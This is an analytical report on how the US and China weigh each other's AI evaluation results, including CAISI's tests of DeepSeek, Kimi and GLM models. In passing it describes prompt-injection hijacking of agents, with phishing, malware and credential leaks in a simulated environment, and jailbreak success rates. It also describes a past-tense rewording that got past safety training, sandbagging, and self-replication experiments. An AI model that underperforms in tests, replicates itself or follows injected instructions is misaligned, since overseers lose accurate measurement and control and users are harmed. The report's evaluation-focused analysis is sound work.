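# Whether the United States and China accept each other's AI evaluation results as evidence of risk

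## What a test result from a rival is worth

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In both countries, companies, universities and official bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for weak safeguards against misuse. Each side sees the results the other publishes but often gives them less weight because of who reported them, regardless of the quality of the test. Whether this discounting is fair affects practical decisions, including whether to restrict a foreign model or hold back a domestic one, and whether the two governments could sign an agreement whose terms depend on measurement.

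The best-known American models come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the leading Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the two groups "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). There is little trust between the two sides. According to the same article, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of "distillation", which here means extracting the abilities of American models to build their own.

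### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, and a safeguard evaluation measures how well it resists misuse. The immediate result is a score. For example, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review computer code, find security flaws and confirm that they are real. Z.ai reported 83.8% for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* takes both figures from a news report, which says that nobody had independently verified them.

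A company or government may use a score to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold fixed beforehand, and then warn others about what they should fear or do. Each step adds judgement. A rival who has the model and the test questions can rerun the test and compare scores. A warning is much harder to check because it also depends on guesses about who would use the model's ability and what obstacles they would face.

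Even the score depends on choices that a reader abroad may never see. One is elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States and Britain but not China, warns that poor elicitation can lead testers to badly misestimate a model. Too little elicitation leaves abilities hidden, and too much tuning to the particular test also distorts the result.

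The effect can be large. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, measured it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They varied the token budget, the total amount of text a model may process before it has to stop (a token is a word or a piece of one). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many disciplines, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12. On HealthBench, a medical test, the extra budget added almost nothing. The gains differed widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems, so the averages are rough. Still, newer models reached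 higher scores at large budgets, so a tester who keeps an old, small budget can increasingly understate what the newest models can do.

Two honest testers can therefore publish scores for the same model that differ by a dozen points. A dishonest tester could favor the home model without inventing any numbers, by giving it a generous budget and the foreign model a tight one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that does not explain how the capability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

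Safeguard results have the same weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense. It also describes "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in tests than elsewhere, so even a careful tester may understate the danger.

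Testers also choose which questions to ask. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can be too easy to separate two strong models, or can measure something other than the ability that matters. Its questions can also leak into training data, so a high score may only show that the model has seen them before. The usual remedy for leaks is a held-out benchmark, whose questions the tester keeps private, but then a rival can't inspect them. For example, in May 2026 American government testers, relying partly on private questions, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek claimed that the model was roughly equal to recent ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also cited an independent index, on which the gap between the two countries had stayed fairly constant.

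The worth of a test result also depends on the tester's access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort this access into grades in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access exposes all the internals and lets the tester retrain the model. Poor access leads testers both to miss dangers and to raise false alarms that more runs and more context would have cleared up. Testers are often short of time too. UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

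How closely a foreign tester can examine a model depends mainly on how the developer distributes it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, study it as closely as they like without asking permission. A closed model is available only through its developer, who decides who may test it. A rival who buys ordinary commercial access to a closed model meets the same filters as any other customer, and those filters can hide what the underlying model can do. Another difficulty is "ensuring the correct model is evaluated", which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the main ones when countries test each other's systems.

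NIST, the American government's standards institute, concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A reader in Beijing or Washington therefore has technical reasons to be cautious about the other side's results, even without suspecting bad faith.

### Who tests whose model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does most of the American testing of Chinese models and has published reports on DeepSeek and others. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without Chinese permission, and anyone who doubts its findings can examine the same models.

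Chinese testing of Chinese models includes Chinese companies' safety commitments and Chinese laboratories' frontier-risk frameworks, which name severe risks from advanced models, set thresholds for them and specify what follows when a model crosses one. The most prominent case of American testing of American models is Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. Chinese testing of American models is the smallest category because the strongest American models are closed. Its main case is a set of self-replication experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai, which used open-weight models from both countries.

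What a rival suspects about a test result depends on whose model was tested and what the tester concluded. When a tester calls a rival's model dangerous, the rival suspects overstatement, meaning that the tester reported more capability or risk than it believes exists, because the claim can be used to argue for restrictions on the rival. When a tester calls a model from its own country safe, the rival suspects understatement, because the claim can be used to argue against restrictions on the tester's own country.

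A company's claim that its own model is dangerous is harder to judge. The claim seems to go against the company's interest, but it may also impress customers, investors and foreign governments, because a model that can break into computers is a powerful product.

The motives below are possible ones. That someone stands to gain from a false report does not show that they made one.

| Who reports | Gain from overstating | Gain from understating |
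|---|---|---|
| US government | Danger in Chinese models supports export controls and bans on their use; strength in American models serves prestige and deterrence | Weakness in Chinese models suggests that export controls work; a low estimate of American risks weakens the case for regulation at home |
| US companies | Powerful models attract sales and investment; danger in Chinese models may bring rules against cheaper competitors | Low risk means lighter regulation and earlier release |
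| Chinese government | Strong Chinese models bring prestige and deterrence, and suggest that export controls have failed; danger in American models supports calls for restraint by the leader | Low capability or risk gives Washington less reason for new controls |
| Chinese companies | High scores attract customers and investors | Low risk reassures foreign buyers and regulators at home |

Export controls here are mainly the American-led restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

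Some of these motives are easy to see. When CAISI's first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates", and took DeepSeek's weakness as proof that reliance on foreign AI is dangerous. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their risks are growing in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", so a Chinese reader can easily see an industrial motive in it. That reader also cannot weigh all of the evidence, because part of the report is a classified annex.

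An American official who wants to show that export controls work would like Chinese models to look weak, while one who wants more controls would like them to look strong. Dismissing a test result because the tester "would say that anyway" is therefore a poor argument unless the critic explains which result the tester would have preferred.

### How far a suspect report should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a reasonable discount looks like. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A trusted tester reports danger 90% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. The reader's new belief, once that tester reports danger, is

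(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%.

Among 100 such models, 20 dangerous and 80 harmless, the trusted tester would flag 18 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the harmless ones, so 18 of 26 alarms, or 69%, would be real. A tester whom the reader suspects of exaggeration, and who reports danger in 60% of harmless models, would also flag 18 dangerous models, but 48 harmless ones. Only 18 of those 66 alarms would be real, so an alarm from this tester would raise the reader's belief that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 27%.

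Distrust also weakens reassuring results. The trusted tester clears 2 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones, so a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger to about 3%. If the reader suspects the tester of hiding problems and thinks it clears 60% of dangerous models, then 12 of the 84 models it clears are dangerous, and a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 14%.

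The same assumptions also give an answer for reports that run against the tester's supposed interest.

| Tester, as the reader sees it | Belief after a report of danger | Belief after a report of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 69% | 3% |
| Suspected of exaggerating danger | 27% | 6% |
| Suspected of hiding danger | 50% | 14% |

Whether a test result goes against the tester's interests matters more than who the tester is. If a tester suspected of exaggerating danger reports that a model is safe, the report is nearly as convincing as one from a trusted tester. If a tester suspected of concealing danger reports that a model is dangerous, belief that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 50%.

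Repeated alarms from suspected exaggerators strengthen the evidence, but slowly. The trusted tester's alarm is nine times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, while the exaggerator's is only one and a half times as likely. It would take six alarms from suspected exaggerators to outweigh one from the trusted tester, and only if their errors were independent. Several agencies of one government would not meet that condition, because they share a budget, a policy and perhaps a source.

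The 60% false-alarm rate consists of 10 percentage points of honest error, which the trusted tester also makes, and 50 points of exaggeration. A better test reduces honest error, but it reduces exaggeration only if the other side can check the work.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. The classic analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender does best by being vague, reporting only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The more alike the two sides' preferences are, the more the message can convey.

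In a simple example, danger ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its level of precaution to match the true danger, while the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher. Exact reporting cannot last, because the sender would exaggerate a little, the receiver would expect this and subtract the exaggeration, and the sender would then exaggerate more.

A coarse report can still be informative. If the sender says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, the receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true danger is 0.3, the sender's ideal response is 0.4, halfway between the two. A sender who knows the danger is lower therefore prefers to say "below", one who knows it is higher prefers to say "above", and neither gains by lying. Once the sender's bias reaches 0.25, even a coarse report conveys no information.

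According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full disclosure is possible when two sides' interests coincide, but when their interests are wholly opposed, cheap talk is "babbling", messages that carry no information. The United States and China fall somewhere between, because both would suffer from an AI-assisted catastrophe but they compete over almost everything else to do with the technology. The model suggests that a broad warning from one to the other might carry some information, while a precise figure would not unless the other side could check it.

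A rival's test result is worth more as evidence when it can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Published tests of open-weight models come close to verifiable disclosure. A tester can leave out inconvenient results, but if it publishes its questions and settings, someone in the other country could repeat the test and expose a false score. A developer's unsupported claim about its own closed model is much closer to cheap talk.

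Where checking is impossible, a party may try to show that it means what it says by sending a costly signal, an act that would be too costly for someone who did not mean or believe what it conveys. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who in the 1970s described signals whose cost to a seller varies with the quality of the product. Buyers can judge quality from such a signal because sellers of bad products find it too costly to copy.

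*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applies the theory of costly signals to relations between states and distinguishes two kinds of signal. A leader can sink costs by spending something now that cannot be recovered, as when a government mobilises troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break. In AI, a company that keeps a profitable model off the market sinks a cost, and one that publicly promises to stop at a stated threshold ties its hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the theory to AI policy between competing states.

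In Quek's experiments on costly signals, most kinds persuaded people no better than free signals when the cost was low, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The exception was what he calls reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but can offset later by keeping its word. When a company restricts a dangerous model, then, the restriction's credibility as a signal depends on how much it really costs the company. If scarcity also brings publicity and higher prices, a company that didn't believe in the danger might do the same.

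A further limit is that Fearon's theory concerns resolve. When a state accepts a loss to show its resolve, its opponent learns most of what it wanted to know. A rival judging a test result needs to know both whether the developer is sincere and whether the evaluation is sound. A developer may forgo a great deal of revenue because it sincerely believes a flawed evaluation. In the example, a costly signal can remove the fifty points of exaggeration but not the ten points of honest error.

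### Discounting, dismissal and disagreement

If a tester is suspected of exaggerating, its report of danger should raise a reader's estimate of the risk by less, but should still raise it as long as the tester reports danger more often when danger exists than when it does not. A reader whose estimate stays at exactly 20% after such a report is claiming that the tester would have reported danger just as often whether or not it existed. That may be true of a particular tester, but it is a strong claim and needs its own evidence.

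In motivated dismissal, the reader starts from a preferred conclusion and rejects evidence against it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals polarized opinion. The subjects were ordinary citizens, and officials with access to technical staff may behave differently. The pattern also does not prove that any one person was irrational, since somebody with good reason to distrust Iran should be slow to update. A single reaction rarely shows whether a dismissal is motivated or reasonable. Better evidence is whether the reader applies the same standard to welcome results, and whether the doubt survives after a party the reader trusts has repeated the test.

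Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) ("American report says China's advanced AI systems threaten US national security") presents a translated study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In their introduction, the editors say that the study's "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the US government for action against China, and that the text does not represent objective fact. They do not contest any particular figure, although some would be easy to test, such as the open-weight DeepSeek-R1's score of 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%.

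Yet the headline presents the same study as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing ground. The publication accepts the flattering half of the study while treating the threatening half with suspicion. Giving the admission extra weight would be justified if it went against the think tank's interest, but it may not, because a think tank that wants action against Chinese AI gains from describing that AI as strong.

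Discounting a rival's statements because of its motives stops being useful when opposite statements are attributed to the same motive. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times concluded that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development want to contain China. The experts were judging policy positions, where a shared motive is quite possible. If Chinese readers treated test results the same way, no American finding, alarming or reassuring, could change their minds.

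Two governments can also believe the same result and disagree about what to do. Suppose both accept the trusted tester's report and put the chance of danger at 69%. Both expect to lose 100 units if the danger is real and nobody acts, so each has an expected loss of 69 units from doing nothing. Suppose also that a pause would remove the danger, but one government would lose 30 units by pausing and the other, which is behind and hopes to catch up, would lose 80. The first will want to pause and the second will not. To outsiders, the second government's refusal would look exactly like disbelief, but more testing would not change its decision.

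## American government tests of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models. The first covered three DeepSeek models, and the other four covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI rated the Chinese models behind the best American ones every time, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which abilities it tested. Some of the later results were more favorable to the Chinese developers than one would have expected from the Commerce Department's first announcement.

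### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI released the first report on September 30, 2025, in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

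The security results were more damaging. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as an email account. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get past the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

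NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its mail. The jailbreaking result is easier to use because the summary gives both rates, but it describes the bare model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using the developer's online service, where a company can add filters.

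Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented these results as proof of American dominance, and others in Washington soon used them too. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies compared Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". Anyone with R1-0528's weights and a collection of known jailbreaks can check the 94% figure, whatever result American officials wanted.

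The second report (CAISI, 2025), released in December 2025 with less publicity than the first, found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also checked the model's answers for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and found about 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English.

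### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

On May 1, 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, CAISI published an evaluation that put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

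| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another computer language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
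| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro scores within seven points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. It trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the other three.

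To get a single rating out of such a table, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

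The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, they equal e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The task's difficulty cancels out, so one number can express the distance between two models on every task.

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. It rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800, a gap of 460 points, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4 Pro's odds. In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which differs only by rounding but puts the same gap at about 14 times the odds. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be about 420 to 500 points, or roughly 10 to 16 times the odds on the first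 scale.

Twelve times the odds is a good deal less than twelve times as many successes, as three imaginary tasks show.

| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance at 12.5 times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 40% |
| Middling | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |
| Average of the three | 50% | 77% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of such tasks would produce scores of 77% and 50%, not far from the 78% and 44% that CAISI measured on PortBench. A benchmark of easy tasks would show almost no gap, and most of the mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's table have become easy for models of this class.

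The formula assumes that each model has one general ability, and V4 Pro fits that assumption poorly. Its 800 points combine near parity in mathematics with a large deficit in hacking. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of new open models, attributes the large gap in the ratings to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's weighting supports this explanation. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally and divided each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks on which V4 Pro was tested, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each carry a fifth of the total, because each is alone in its area, and PortBench carries a tenth. These three benchmarks would then carry half of the total weight, compared with a fifth for all the mathematics benchmarks together.

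It may be reasonable to weight hacking and programming heavily, since those abilities are more dangerous than contest mathematics. But the eight-month lag then partly reflects a judgement about which abilities matter, and someone who accepted the same scores but weighted them differently would get a different lag.

### Why DeepSeek's figures look better

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own technical report. A developer that can choose its tests will favor those on which its model does well, even if every score is accurate. CAISI states that it committed to its whole set of benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. That is the right response to the charge that it chose tests on which DeepSeek's model does badly.

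CAISI did not say when it committed to its list of benchmarks, or deposit the list where outsiders could check it. The list has also changed from one report to the next. None of the three decisive benchmarks was in CAISI's table for Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier, and ARC-AGI-2 was missing again from the GLM-5.2 report in July. These changes do not prove anything improper, since testers have to replace benchmarks that have become too easy, but a tester who makes a new commitment for each report can still choose different benchmarks between reports. CAISI also drew a chart in two halves to contrast its findings with DeepSeek's. One half shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which V4 Pro looks roughly level with the leading American models. The other half shows only benchmarks from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro lags, so it does not represent the whole set.

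The two sets of figures don't conflict where they overlap. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly. The match is good evidence that CAISI had not crippled the model and that DeepSeek had not invented that score. It is weaker evidence about the programming and hacking tests, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, because GPQA-Diamond has only multiple-choice questions, while those tests require the model to work through many steps with software tools.

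Brand and Lambert think the test fell short in how it ran the models. CAISI gave every model the same simple program for using tools and a fixed budget, equivalent to 1 million tokens for PortBench and for the hacking puzzles. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would let each model use the one that suits it best. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for similar reasons. The criticism applies to the American models too, and it is hard to say which side a better set-up would help more. Brand believes the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

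They also point out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with the item response model. CAISI marks the score as an estimate. Such an estimate is not necessarily biased, but it rests on fewer tasks, and this benchmark alone determines the result in its area.

### The trouble with private questions

CAISI describes two of its benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, as held out and uncontaminated. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did badly on both. This result is consistent with DeepSeek having trained on public test questions or tuned its model toward similar ones. It is also consistent with CAISI having built a private test that happened to suit American models. A reader in Beijing who can't see the questions can't tell from CAISI's report alone which explanation is right.

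CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag looks normal for private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, compared open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Several organizations ran the private ones, including METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and the ARC Prize Foundation. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The team suspects that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or train toward the tests.

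The same team lists reasons why private tests might exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use another company's copy of a Chinese model instead of the developer's own service, and that copy may perform slightly worse. CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights itself. Leaks on the American side are harder to rule out. CAISI defines "semi-private" as meaning that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the word "uncontaminated". In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI says it used cloud services to access the OpenAI and Anthropic models but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Private questions therefore pass through American companies' systems but not Chinese ones. Nobody has shown that any company kept or used the questions, but outsiders can't exclude the possibility, and such a leak would widen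 the apparent American lead.

V4 Pro's rating depends less on trusting CAISI than the complaint about secret questions suggests. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark, so DeepSeek could run it in full and publish the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private body, holds the semi-private set and could score V4 Pro itself. CAISI's way of scoring that benchmark also doesn't seem to single out Chinese models. A reader commenting on the WeirdML team's analysis noted that the foundation's own figures for two American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are about six points higher than CAISI's. Only PortBench is entirely under CAISI's control, and by the weighting above it makes up about a tenth of V4 Pro's rating.

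### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two reports in July 2026 focused more on danger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI made some effort to bring out the model's abilities. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, and on the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who wanted to make the model look weak could have left it out without saying so.

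The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set it in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. When CAISI tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Readers who suspect CAISI of exaggerating the danger of Chinese models have the most reason to believe findings like this, because they favor a Chinese model.

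Six days after that assessment, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which relied on two tests. The first was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports exact scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

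The second test was The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks. It consists of a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. They added that the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

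Britain's part in the test makes it somewhat harder to dismiss as American propaganda. UK AISI had its own range and its own record of testing open and closed models, so its errors were unlikely to be the same as CAISI's. But it is an agency of a close American ally, so Chinese readers could hardly regard it as neutral.

British involvement does not fix the comparison's weaknesses. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the agencies could run. Small differences in set-up also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench here, but 21.4%, with a stated margin of 0.9, in CAISI's assessment earlier that month. The three-point difference is small compared with a gap of 44 points, but it shows that the stated margins leave out some of the uncertainty.

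A larger problem is that people outside the two governments can repeat only half of the comparison. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the report came out, so Chinese researchers could soon check the 32.2% themselves. They could not check the 76.2% average, because the agencies did not name the models behind it and had tested them with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange.

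In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure what their models could do, and switched them on to measure how well the models resisted misuse. Both choices make sense, because the first shows a model's full ability and the second shows what a customer would encounter. But since the two results come from different configurations, reading them together can make it seem that a single American product is very good at hacking and also refuses to do it.

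### Prices and politics

The 2025 report claimed that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, which is small and cheap. In 2026 CAISI explained that it had chosen a model to compare with V4 Pro by excluding American models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

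CAISI's cost comparison excluded expensive American models, so it could not show that American models are expensive. UK AISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a model of similar hacking ability, on tasks that both always solved. V4 Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons can be correct, because CAISI's suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model and UK AISI's compares models with similar hacking ability. CAISI's choice of models was less favorable to DeepSeek, but its 2026 result still mostly favored DeepSeek.

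The Decoder commented that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and the Action Plan has it look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. This mandate determines which models CAISI tests and which faults it looks for, which is why its tests cover Communist Party talking points. Whether the mandate also biases the scores is a separate question, and CAISI has published several results that a biased evaluator might have left out, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

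It is also unclear whether a politically minded tester in Washington would have preferred to find a long lag or a short one. The House Homeland Security Committee, which wants tougher action on Chinese models, wrote of their "near-frontier performance" in November 2026, and CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag did little to support that argument.

### Four months or eight

Other testers have published estimates of the lag, most of them shorter than CAISI's for V4 Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking alone at four to seven months.

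| Estimate | Models compared | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro against American models | Five areas, partly private tests | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | Overall; hacking | About 6; about 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open against best closed | Broad index | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
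| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open against best closed | Private tests; public tests | 8–10; 4–6 |

The WeirdML team compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. But when the team repeated its analysis with Chinese open models only, the results for the period since mid-2024 were basically the same.

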